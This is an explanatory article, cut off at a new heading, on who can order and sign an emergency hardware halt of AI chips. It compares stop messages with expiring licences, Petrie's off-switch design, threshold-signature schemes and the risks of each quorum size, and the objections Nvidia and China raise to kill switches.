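# Who can order and sign an emergency halt of AI chips: authority, key custody and multi-party approval

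## How a signature can stop a chip, and which powers someone must hold

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), built to train and run AI models. Several researchers have proposed ways to stop these chips in an emergency, for example if a laboratory finds that a common training method produces dangerous systems, or if smugglers deliver a shipment to a buyer barred by export law. An operator can already cut a building's power or close a customer's cloud account. A hardware halt would instead work inside the chip, through a mechanism in the silicon or the firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the chip) that makes the chip stop computing.

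A chip with a halt mechanism must distinguish real orders from forged ones, and nearly all the proposals use a digital signature for this. Someone must hold the key that makes the signature, and someone, not necessarily the same person, must have the right to order the halt.

### Signatures, firmware and the root of trust

A digital signature depends on two numbers that a computer generates together, a signing key and a public key. The owner keeps the signing key secret, but anyone may have the public key. A computer uses the signing key to calculate a short string, the signature, from a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature belongs to that message and came from that signing key. If someone changes a single character of the message, the check fails. Calculating the signing key from the public key would take an impractical amount of computing, so a device can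 store the public key without hiding it.

A valid signature shows that someone used the key, but not that they had the right to use it, and a chip cannot check whether they did.

Chipmakers already use signatures to protect firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed and existing mechanisms, cites the research organisation RAND on how this works in Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center GPU. Nvidia fuses keys into the chip at manufacture. When the chip starts, it verifies the signature on its firmware before running it, which is called secure boot. In practice, the GPU's owner cannot load firmware that Nvidia has not signed. Engineers call the fused keys and the circuits that use them the root of trust, because every later check depends on them and nothing on the chip checks them.

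Attestation uses signatures in the other direction. The chip signs a report about itself, and an outsider checks it. Nvidia describes the procedure in its introduction to Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data centers. The GPU measures its own configuration and signs the measurements with certificates that trace back to Nvidia's root of trust. An Nvidia server then compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The chip has to keep its signing key secret, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear whether current chips could protect such a key from a physical attack. A halt mechanism can avoid this problem because the chip needs only the public key.

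### A message that must arrive, or a licence that must not lapse

Designers can build a halt in two ways. An authority can send a running chip a signed command to stop, but the chip keeps running if the command never arrives. Alternatively, the chip can require an operating licence, which is a signed permission that expires. The chip then stops when its licence runs out unless it has received a new one.

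Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chooses the licence because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places, behind physical shielding, with no internet connection. The people most likely to hold such chips also have the most reason to block a stop message, and they could do so with a metal room and an unplugged cable. With a licence, isolating a chip would not keep it running, because it could not renew its permission.

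His argument is weaker for chips in known data centers whose operators cooperate. A stop message could reach those chips in seconds, while a licence lets them run until it expires.

With licensing, any failure of the signing system also halts the chips. Petrie notes that if an attacker destroyed all copies of the signing key, the chips would stop permanently, so he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. A thief who stole the key that signs stop messages could shut down other people's accelerators, whereas one who stole a licensing key could issue unlimited licences and keep the chips that received them running despite any halt order.

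### Petrie's off-switch, step by step

Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across each accelerator. Every block guards some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data, and each works independently of the others:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance stands at zero, and the block withholds its operation.
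2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and sends it out of the chip. The chip's owner would probably pass it on to the authorizer, the body that holds the signing key.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs a licence that is valid for that nonce alone and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block raises its usage allowance by a set amount.
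5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip, and the chip's calculations fail.

The nonce prevents an owner from saving an old licence and using it again. Petrie gives it 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values. He reckons that a million chips drawing licences twice a day for five years would consume some 36 trillion of them, so the chance that a new nonce matches one already approved is about one in 10²⁵. (His factors reach 36 trillion only with 10,000 blocks on a chip. The footnote has 1,000, which would make the chance ten times smaller.)

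The number of blocks is the main defence against physical attack. To free a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary logic around them. Petrie estimates about 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

The allowance counts operations rather than time, so a busy chip would stop soon after the last licence, while an idle one could keep its allowance for as long as it had power. The amount that each licence adds therefore determines the delay before a halt takes effect. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network does not stop legitimate work, but that is too slow for an emergency that calls for a halt within hours.

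Petrie also wants the public key hardwired at manufacture, to prevent tampering and mistakes. Nobody could then replace it in a finished chip, so whoever supplies the key to the factory decides whose signature the chip will accept for its working life.

He would also include some blocks that don't use public-key cryptography, in case quantum computers break it. One variant shares a 256-bit secret with the authorizer. Another uses no cryptography. The block and the authorizer share 10,000 secret bits, and each nonce selects 50 that a valid licence must contain. With monthly licences and some restarts, five years would require about 100 licences and expose at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who had recorded them all would know about half of any 50 selected and would have to guess the other 25. Trying all 2²⁵ combinations at one per second would take about a year. These variants would make custody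 harder, because the authorizer would have to guard a copy of the chips' secrets as well as a signing key.

All of this exists only as a design. Petrie concedes that a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate use, and that operators of isolated data centers may object to sending out about 10 kilobytes of nonces they cannot read.

### Licences for chips that already exist

Petrie's blocks would need new silicon, but some authors think firmware could sooner provide offline licensing, in which the chip needs a licence but no permanent connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) presents offline licensing as an option that governments and AI developers might adopt later, if the risks warranted it or if they had to deal with less trusted actors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that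 a firmware update, together with secure boot, might add licences to current chips. A regulator or treaty partner would sign each licence, which would name the chip and the date the licence expires. Staff could carry it into an isolated site on a physical drive.

That route depends on the manufacturer, because secure boot accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. A regulator with its own licensing key could not use it on an Nvidia GPU until Nvidia signed a firmware update that recognised the key.

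Proposals also differ in what happens at expiry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a budget of calculations that a regulator or treaty body must renew when it runs out. Until then, the chip shuts down or slows severely. In the RAND scheme that Ansari reports, a GPU without a licence would drop to 1% of its performance. Ansari compares this with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that already switches processor features on by licence.

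### Five powers

To halt accelerators and later restart them, people must exercise five separate powers, and the two designs make different demands on each.

| Power | With a stop message | With an operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Order the chips to stop | Order an end to renewals |
| Signing | Sign the stop message | Refuse to sign renewals |
| Delivering | Get the message to every chip | Nothing to deliver; the chip's holder must fetch renewals |
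| Checking | Chip verifies the message and obeys it | Chip verifies each licence and counts down |
| Lifting | Sign a restart order, if the design has one | Sign licences again |

Petrie does not cover who should decide to halt chips, beyond naming domestic regulators and the parties to an international agreement as candidates. The power to sign belongs to the keyholder, the person or body that physically controls the key. A threshold signature would divide that power among *n* keyholders, any *k* of whom could sign together.

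In Petrie's design, the chip's owner delivers the messages the chip needs to keep running. A hostile owner who blocked these messages would only stop their own chips. If the halt depended on a stop message instead, the owner could defeat it by blocking that message.

Engineers decide how the chip checks a signature, and a foreign government would have to trust them. To address this, Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips. A related proposal, flexHEG, would move the check to a tamper-resistant processor beside the accelerator.

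The power to lift a halt gets the least attention and may cause the most trouble, because a keyholder who can withhold licences can also prolong a halt after the decision-maker has ended it.

In an invented case, Helen Pritchard heads a national AI regulator and has the legal power to order a halt. At nine one evening, she orders one against a cluster of 20,000 accelerators. Another agency keeps the signing key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs without releasing the key. The duty officer there can operate the device but has no authority to make decisions. The cluster received a day's worth of licences at six, so its chips can run for about 21 more hours regardless of her order. If the order reaches the duty officer overnight and he withholds the next batch, the chips stop the following evening. If it goes to the inbox of a colleague on leave, the renewal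 goes out on schedule and the chips keep running despite her lawful order.

Suppose the official who ordered the halt learns two days later that the alarm was mistaken. She can cancel the order at once, but the chips stay idle until the duty officer signs new licences and the cluster's staff load them. The duty officer could also have stopped the cluster when there was no alarm, by failing to sign new licences. That would have been a false halt, because the chips would have stopped as designed without a decision by anyone with the authority to stop them.

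### What exists in late 2026

Signed firmware and attestation are in commercial use. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to install it. The service can show where a processor is. Nvidia describes its software agent as read-only, and the agent offers attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. When Nvidia announced the service, it said "There is no kill switch," according to Wccftech, and denied that it or any remote actor could disable its GPUs.

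Off-switches and hardware-enforced licences do not exist as products. Ansari classes both as requiring research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. He rates signing by several parties lower, as speculative. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If work began now, that point would come between 2032 and the end of 2034.

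The Chip Security Act is the closest American legislation comes to mandating a halt, but it doesn't include one. Reuters reported that an early plan by Bill Foster, a physicist and congressman, combined tracking of exported chips with rules to stop chips from booting if they lacked a proper export licence. The bill that followed in May 2025 kept the tracking but not the boot rules. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

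By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to put it into the final text, according to unnamed people cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (2026). Congress still had to pass the defence package before the Act could become law, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the Act's chances looked good.

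In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in an interview, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

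Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out that tracking would show where a diverted chip had gone but would not stop it from running. Foster says he will introduce a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. The bill would have to specify who signs those licences.

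## How signing power is split among several keyholders

If one agency holds the signing key, someone could steal it by breaking into one place or force its use by threatening one duty officer. To guard against theft, Petrie proposes a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to use the key, but he doesn't say how many. Cryptographers have several ways to divide a key, which differ in what the chip must check and in what happens when a keyholder leaves, refuses to sign or can't be found.

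### Shamir's secret sharing

In 1979 the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published the basic method for splitting a key among several holders. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while a single point lies on many lines.

Suppose that any two of three keyholders, Ana, Boris and Chen, should be able to recover a secret number, and that none of them should be able to do it alone. A dealer does the arithmetic modulo 17, which means that he divides every result by 17 and keeps only the remainder. (Real systems use a prime number of about 76 digits instead.) The secret is 11. The dealer picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line f(x) = 11 + 5x. At x = 0 the line has the value 11. Each keyholder gets a different point:

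- Ana gets f(1) = 16.
- Boris gets f(2) = 21, which leaves 4.
- Chen gets f(3) = 26, which leaves 9.

Ana and Boris find the secret by doubling her number and subtracting his. This gives 2 × 16 − 4 = 28, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17. Ana and Chen use different multipliers, 10 for her number and 8 for his. Their total is 160 + 72 = 232, which also leaves 11. The multipliers depend only on which keyholders take part, so they can be public.

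Ana can't rule out any possible secret using her number alone, however much computing power she has, because for each secret from 0 to 16, exactly one slope gives a line through her point.

A larger quorum needs a higher-degree curve. Three points determine a parabola, so a 3-of-5 scheme hides the secret in a parabola and gives each of the five keyholders one point on it.

Secret sharing alone suits backups better than daily signing. To sign, the keyholders would have to combine their shares on one computer, and whoever controlled that computer could copy the whole key.

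### Signing without assembling the key

With a threshold signature, the keyholders never assemble the full key. The best-documented threshold scheme is FROST. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies it in enough detail for a programmer to build. The Internet Research Task Force published the document for information, not as a standard.

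FROST produces Schnorr signatures. An ordinary Schnorr signer with the key *s* picks a fresh random number *r* and publishes a commitment to it, a value that fixes *r* without revealing it. The signer then hashes the commitment, the public key and the message to get a number *c*, called the challenge, and computes z = r + c × s. The commitment and *z* form the signature. Because *c* is public, the formula only adds secret numbers and multiplies them by public ones. Each keyholder can therefore apply it to their own share, and the results add up to the *z* that the whole key would have given.

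Connolly and colleagues leave key generation out of their signing protocol, but an appendix describes how a dealer can generate the key and split it into shares. The dealer has to generate good random numbers, keep the shares confidential and delete the key afterwards. A dealer who secretly kept a copy could sign alone, and nobody could tell those signatures from genuine ones. Governments that distrust one another would be unlikely to accept such a dealer.

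Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each keyholder creates a random secret and splits it into shares for the group, and everyone adds up the shares they receive. For example, working modulo 17, Ana picks the line 4 + x, Boris picks 6 + 13x and Chen picks 1 + 8x. At x = 1, Ana's point, the lines equal 5, 2 and 9, which add up to 16, the same share she had before. The three lines add up to 11 + 5x, but nobody has ever seen the secret key, 11. Each keyholder also publishes commitments to their line so that the others can check the shares they receive.

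**Signing.** A coordinator, who holds no secrets, picks at least *k* keyholders and runs two rounds:

1. In round one, each signer generates two random nonces and sends the coordinator a commitment to each.
2. Round two begins when the coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of commitments.
3. Each signer hashes the public key, the message and the list into a binding factor, which merges the two nonces into one. This ties the nonces to one message and one group of signers, and it blocks a forgery attack that worked on earlier schemes.
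4. Each signer computes a signature share from the merged nonce, the key share, the public multiplier and the challenge, and then deletes the nonces.
5. The coordinator adds the shares and checks the total against the group's public key.

Suppose Ana and Boris sign with merged nonces of 4 and 7 and a challenge of 3, with all arithmetic modulo 17. Ana computes 4 + 2 × 16 × 3 = 100 ≡ 15, and Boris computes 7 − 4 × 3 = −5 ≡ 12. Their shares add up to 27 ≡ 10. One signer with the whole key and a nonce of 11 would get the same result, 11 + 3 × 11 = 44 ≡ 10. The chip makes one ordinary check against one public key, which doesn't reveal that two people signed.

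A FROST signing attempt fails if even one chosen signer sends a bad share or goes silent, which matters in an emergency. The coordinator can trace a bad share to its sender, but the protocol does not detect silence, so the coordinator needs a time limit. If *k* of the *n* keyholders are honest and available, and the coordinator drops at least one culprit after every failure, at most *n* − *k* attempts can fail. An add-on protocol called ROAST makes FROST robust against such sabotage. A coordinator could also refuse to start, but the keyholders can sign without one by sending their messages directly to each other.

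Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message before signing it. This would be difficult with Petrie's licences, because a keyholder who sees only the random number (nonce) from a security block can't know which chip it came from. The keyholders would need a reliable list that matches nonces to chips. Otherwise, someone could use a false entry to get a licence for a cluster under a halt order.

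If a million chips had 1,000 blocks each, and every block needed a new licence twice a day, the keyholders would have to sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 every second. People couldn't approve these one by one, so the keyholders' machines would sign automatically. A keyholder who wanted to halt the chips would have to switch their machine off or give it a list of chips to refuse.

### Multisignature, ECDSA and smart cards

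In a plain multisignature, each keyholder has their own complete key. The chip stores all *n* public keys and accepts a message once it has verified signatures from *k* keyholders. The keyholders can sign separately and in any order, and anyone who sees the signatures knows who approved. A FROST signature doesn't show who signed, so an investigator would have to rely on the records of the signing session.

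Petrie's security blocks check ECDSA signatures, a widely used type, but FROST produces Schnorr signatures. FROST would therefore not work with his circuits unless he changed them, even in the version built on P-256, a standard elliptic curve that ECDSA also uses. ECDSA is harder to split because the signer has to divide by a secret nonce, which keyholders can't do by adding up separate results. Threshold ECDSA schemes use multiparty computation, in which the keyholders exchange extra messages to calculate with hidden numbers, and they produce an ordinary ECDSA signature.

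A hardware security module (HSM) can also enforce a quorum. The whole key stays inside the device, which signs only after *k* of *n* people have presented their smart cards, as with the root key of the internet's domain name system. The chip again checks one ordinary signature. But the device has to be in some country, whose government could seize it or cut its power. Anyone who defeated its protections would get the whole key without any of the cards.

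| Arrangement | What the chip checks | Who can tell which keyholders approved | Replacing a keyholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multisignature | *k* signatures, against *n* public keys | Anyone who sees the signatures | The chip needs a new list of public keys |
| FROST | One Schnorr signature, against one public key | Holders of the signing records | The group makes new shares; the public key stays |
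| Threshold ECDSA | One ECDSA signature, against one public key | Holders of the signing records | The group makes new shares; the public key stays |
| HSM with smart cards | One ordinary signature, against one public key | Whoever can read the device's log | The operators issue new cards; the key stays |

Keyholders can replace their shares without changing the key. Suppose a thief has copied Ana's share. The three keyholders jointly generate a random line that passes through zero at x = 0, say 3x, and each adds the line's value at their own x to their share. Modulo 17, their new shares are 2, 10 and 1. Ana and Boris can still recover the secret, since 2 × 2 − 10 = −6, which is 11 modulo 17. If the thief combined Ana's old share, 16, with Boris's new one, the result would be 2 × 16 − 10 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17 and not the secret.

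The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks designers to plan for a mobile adversary, who corrupts one keyholder after another over many signing sessions (Brandão and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*). If the keyholders refresh their shares every month, this adversary has one month to collect the *k* shares needed to sign.

The same technique can bring in a new keyholder or change *k*. But the old shares don't expire. If *k* former keyholders kept theirs, they could still sign together, and the chip would accept the signature because its public key hadn't changed. The group has to trust that enough people deleted their old shares.

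Threshold signing still seems the better choice for a chip with hardwired keys, such as Petrie's, if the membership may change. With a multisignature, a country that joined the agreement later would have no key in chips made before it joined, and a country that left would keep its vote in existing chips for as long as they worked. With threshold signing, however, the group would lose the public record of who approved a halt.

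### Standards and quantum computers

NIST published its call for threshold schemes in January 2026. Any threshold signature submitted for one of NIST's standards must pass the ordinary verification procedure, so a chip wouldn't need a special circuit to check it. NIST lists 60 entries, including FROST, from three rounds of previews that ended in October. At least seven offer threshold or two-party ECDSA, and three offer threshold versions of ML-DSA, NIST's main quantum-resistant signature standard.

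NIST is still some way from a standard. It wants to collect reference material and plans an initial report for about 2027. The call set a date of 19 October 2026 for complete submissions, but in November NIST had not yet confirmed the deadlines. Its separate notes on threshold Schnorr signatures have been a draft since August 2022, according to its list of publications.

The criteria also don't quite fit an emergency halt. Brandão and Peralta require a proof that a scheme stays secure when some participants cheat, but they let designers treat availability as less than critical. A scheme can therefore qualify even if one cheating participant can abort the signing. Keyholders who had to sign a stop message within hours would also need assurance that a cheating participant couldn't block it.

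A large enough quantum computer could calculate the signing key from a Schnorr or ECDSA public key, even if the keyholders had split the key. NIST plans to disallow such signatures by 2035. The estimate Ansari cites implies that chips with off-switches would come into wide use between 2032 and 2034 at the earliest. If they did, an ECDSA key hardwired into them would be disallowed within about three years. Brandão and Peralta note that the ban would not rule out hybrids, which combine one of these signatures with a quantum-resistant one and stay secure as long as either holds. Keyholders using a hybrid would need shares of two keys.

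ML-DSA signing is hard to split among keyholders. The signer computes a candidate signature and must discard it if it could reveal something about the key. This test uses the secret, so keyholders with shares have to run it jointly, which takes extra rounds of communication. According to *TALUS* (2026), schemes with few rounds work only for a handful of parties, and schemes for many parties need many rounds per signature. *TALUS* does much of the work before there is a message to sign. With one common setting, about 32% of random nonces are usable, so the keyholders need about three tries on average, which they could make in advance.

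*FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) reports that no earlier scheme for quorums of 9 to 32 signers combined the standard signature size, a practical success rate and compatibility with existing verifiers. One family of schemes could handle any quorum by adding random noise, but its signatures were about 17 kilobytes long, roughly five times the standard size. The lack of a suitable scheme would affect a treaty body that wanted ten governments to sign, but not a 3-of-5 or 5-of-7 group.

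### The power to refuse

If *k* of *n* keyholders must sign, n − k + 1 refusals prevent a signature, because fewer than *k* keyholders are left. Three refusals are therefore enough to block either a 3-of-5 or a 5-of-7 scheme.

What a refusal does depends on the design of the halt. If the keyholders sign stop messages, any *k* of them can halt the chips and any n − k + 1 can block the halt. If they sign operating licences, any *k* can keep the chips running and any n − k + 1 can halt them by refusing. For seven keyholders:

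| Shares needed to sign | Stop message: needed to halt | Stop message: needed to block a halt | Licence: needed to halt | Licence: needed to keep chips running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Ansari reports that the designers of flexHEG, the processor beside each accelerator, have proposed an operating licence that would need approval from all, or a majority, of a set of governments. If approval had to be unanimous, any single government could halt every chip by declining to sign, so requiring unanimity would make a rash halt easier.

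If chips halt when keyholders withhold licences, treaty drafters who wanted a halt to require five of seven governments would have to set the licence threshold at three. Three governments could then keep licensing chips against the wishes of the other four, and a thief would need only three key shares to sign licences. With an odd number of keyholders and a bare-majority threshold, a halt takes the same number of keyholders whether they sign a halt order or refuse to sign licences. With six keyholders and a threshold of four, three can halt the chips by refusing to sign licences, while a halt order needs four signatures.

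Ansari lists how to handle a signatory who doesn't respond as an open question for any scheme in which several parties must sign. Mathematically, silence is the same as refusal, because neither produces a signature share. If the chips need a signed licence to keep running, an unresponsive keyholder helps to halt them, but if they need a signed stop message to halt, that keyholder helps to keep them running. A treaty could count silence as consent, but the share would still be missing unless a machine signed automatically.

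Theft, coercion and absence have opposite effects in the two designs:

| Event | If *k* must sign a stop message | If *k* must sign a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A thief obtains *k* shares | The thief can order false halts | The thief can license chips despite a halt order |
| Someone forces *k* keyholders to sign | False halt | Chips keep running despite a halt order |
| Someone forces n − k + 1 keyholders to refuse | Nobody can order a halt | False halt, once the licences run out |
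| n − k + 1 keyholders are unreachable | Nobody can order a halt until some return | False halt, unless some return before the licences run out |
| An attacker destroys n − k + 1 shares for good | The power to halt is lost | The chips stop permanently |

The last row adds to Petrie's concern about a destroyed licensing key. With a 5-of-7 scheme, an attacker could block signing by destroying only three shares and their backups. More backups would reduce that risk, but each one gives a thief another copy to steal. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would unlock only part of the stock. This helps only if the keyholders don't store the shares for every batch in the same safe.

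A designer could avoid some of these trade-offs by building both mechanisms into the chip, with separate keys. A low signing threshold for licences would make an accidental halt unlikely, and the parties could agree on a separate threshold for the stop message used to halt the chips deliberately. This wouldn't help against a hostile owner who blocked the stop message, because the low licence threshold would make it harder for keyholders to halt the chips by refusing to sign licences.

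### Theft against absence

A higher threshold makes a quorum harder to steal but also harder to assemble. To see how much, suppose each keyholder has an illustrative 5% chance of being compromised over some period and 20% chance of being unreachable when needed, and that these events are independent.

In a 3-of-5 scheme, a thief must compromise at least three of the five keyholders to sign an order. If each keyholder independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%, because there are ten possible sets of three. Adding the chances of four and five brings the total to about 0.12%. If at least three keyholders are unreachable, too few remain to sign. The chance of this is about 5.8% if each keyholder independently has a 20% chance of being unreachable.

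| Scheme | Thief gets a quorum | No quorum within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 10.4% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.02% | 3.3% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 14.8% |

Requiring 5 of 7 keyholders to sign, instead of 3 of 5, makes it about 190 times less likely that a thief gets enough keys to sign, but about two and a half times more likely that too few keyholders are available. Moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-7 lowers both risks, because it adds keyholders and still requires only a bare majority.

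At a 14.8% failure rate, about one stop message in seven would fail at the first attempt. If the keyholders sign licences instead, a renewal would fail at the same rate even though nobody wants a halt. If licences expired twice a day and the keyholders could not retry in time, a 5-of-7 group would stop the chips by accident every three or four days on average. Licences would therefore need automatic signing or a life long enough for absent keyholders to return, though a longer life would delay every deliberate halt.

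The table's weak assumption is that keyholders fail independently. They may use the same model of HSM, employ the same contractor or live under the same government. Thieves have taken several keys in one operation from groups that shared control of cryptocurrency. If keyholders always failed together, every scheme in the table would have a 5% chance of failing through theft and a 20% chance of failing through absence, whatever its threshold.

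Even a little correlation removes most of the benefit of a high threshold. Suppose that, on top of the independent risks, a flaw in shared software has a 0.1% chance of exposing every share at once. A thief's chance of getting enough shares to sign is then about 0.22% with 3-of-5 and 0.10% with 5-of-7. The higher threshold is only about twice as safe against theft, compared with 190 times if the risks were all independent, and it is still much more likely to leave the group without a quorum.

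Suppose three of the keyholders in a 5-of-7 scheme work in one building, and a thief or power cut there affects all three or none. Each keyholder still has a 5% chance of having their key stolen and a 20% chance of being out of reach. But the chance of a stolen quorum rises from 0.0006% to 0.07%, and the chance that no quorum is within reach rises from 14.8% to about 22%. The three could also block any signature, so whoever controlled the building could prevent a halt that needs a signed stop message, or cause one where chips need signed licences to keep running.

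The calculation also assumes that thefts are random, though a thief would look for the most careless keyholders. Absences might not be random either, because the emergency that called for a halt could also cut communications or send officials home. Under the illustrative percentages, a 4-of-7 group with independent members would be less vulnerable to both theft and absence than the 5-of-7 group with three members in one building. Its risk of failure would be 0.02% rather than 0.07% for theft, and 3.3% rather than 22% for absence.

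## The case for no built-in halt key, or for leaving the switch with companies

A quorum makes a halt key harder to steal or misuse, but the risk disappears only if nobody builds the key into the chip. Nvidia argues that chips should not have one. Some politicians who want an emergency switch would leave it with the companies that develop AI systems. Under either policy, no government could stop the chips with its own signature.

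### Nvidia's argument

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025), Nvidia opposes hardware controls that could disable a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. It also opposes backdoors, which are ways into a system that bypass its normal protections. Nvidia says its chips have neither.

The case against a built-in halt key starts from defence in depth, the practice of layering safeguards so that no single flaw can compromise a system or shut it down. A kill switch would give an attacker one way around every layer, and Nvidia calls it "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company says its GPUs are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and casino machines, which suggests how widely the damage could spread.

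That list goes well beyond what the current proposals would cover. Petrie's off-switch is for AI accelerators, so a halt wouldn't stop a games console, but it could stop cloud services that hospitals or airlines run on those accelerators. A threshold signature answers part of the objection, but it doesn't help if the circuit that checks signatures has a flaw. Every chip of that design would share the flaw, and nobody could patch a hardwired circuit. Nvidia's description of a built-in switch as "a permanent flaw beyond user control" fits this case well.

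Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted from 1993. The chip was supposed to offer strong encryption while preserving government access through key escrow, in which a third party keeps copies of the keys that unlock users' messages. Nvidia says that researchers found fundamental flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the system, that the escrowed keys were a central target for attackers, and that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

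The Clipper precedent is good evidence about custody and confidence. The government was open about its access, so Clipper counts against openly declared halt mechanisms as well as hidden ones. But someone who steals an escrowed decryption key can read messages for years without the owner noticing, while a false halt is obvious at once, and the keyholders can reverse it if they still control the key. A false halt does damage faster, though, and may harm people who didn't know they depended on the chips.

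Nvidia also distinguishes optional software from hardware controls. A phone's owner can choose to turn on a feature that locates the phone or wipes it remotely, whereas Nvidia compares a GPU kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Petrie's design differs somewhat from this, because the owner would know about the security blocks and would request each licence. But the owner couldn't refuse the arrangement and keep using the chip, so the objection about consent still applies.

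Chip owners sometimes want to track their own chips. Two people told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its Tensor AI chips across its data centers to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an opt-in tracking product that customers would install themselves.

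About a year later, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some overseas cloud providers, partly so that the US Commerce Department could audit their chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TechRadar notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for refusing. The change weakens the distinction between optional software and imposed control, since a supplier can make optional software compulsory by contract. Some distinction remains, because the tool only reads data and a customer could physically remove it.

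In its statement, Nvidia mentions the risk of misuse but never discusses an AI system that its developers can't control, so it doesn't weigh the harm a halt might prevent.

### The Chinese summons

A dispute in China gave some support to Nvidia's warning about lost trust. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over concerns that someone could track its H20 data-center chips and turn them off remotely. The regulator demanded an explanation and documents, Fortune (2025) reported. It invoked China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT World (2025). Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. Multiplayer.it's *NVIDIA risponde alla Cina* treats the company's longer statement as a reply to these accusations.

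The regulator based its case on American sources. According to Xinhua (2025), the Chinese state news agency, it cited US lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that American AI experts had disclosed that tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies for Nvidia chips were mature. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, discussed the summons alongside the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton had introduced in May. Congress hadn't passed the bill, and it contained no halt requirement, but the proposal still gave a foreign government grounds to question chips already on sale.

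It's harder to say how much the episode reveals about buyers in general. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, notes that the summons came days after US-China trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after the Trump administration reversed its ban on H20 exports. Beijing may have wanted leverage as well as answers. Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centers was near zero by August 2026, according to The Standard, but American export controls alone could explain much of that, so the figure isn't a reliable measure of lost trust.

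China is also the country whose access to chips the American rules are meant to limit, so its buyers would distrust an American halt key whatever its safeguards. Buyers in countries on good terms with Washington would be a better test, but there is little evidence about them. Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, a column in India's Business Standard, calls remote shutdown a new risk to national technological sovereignty. So the worry exists outside China, but nobody has published figures on how many sales chipmakers would lose because of a halt feature.

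The summons supports only the narrower conclusion that a buyer's government will ask who holds the key and may not believe a denial. A chipmaker can't easily prove that a chip has no hidden switch. Proving that Petrie's switch does only what he says would also be hard, because he would have to let outsiders take his chips apart.

### A switch that causes the disaster

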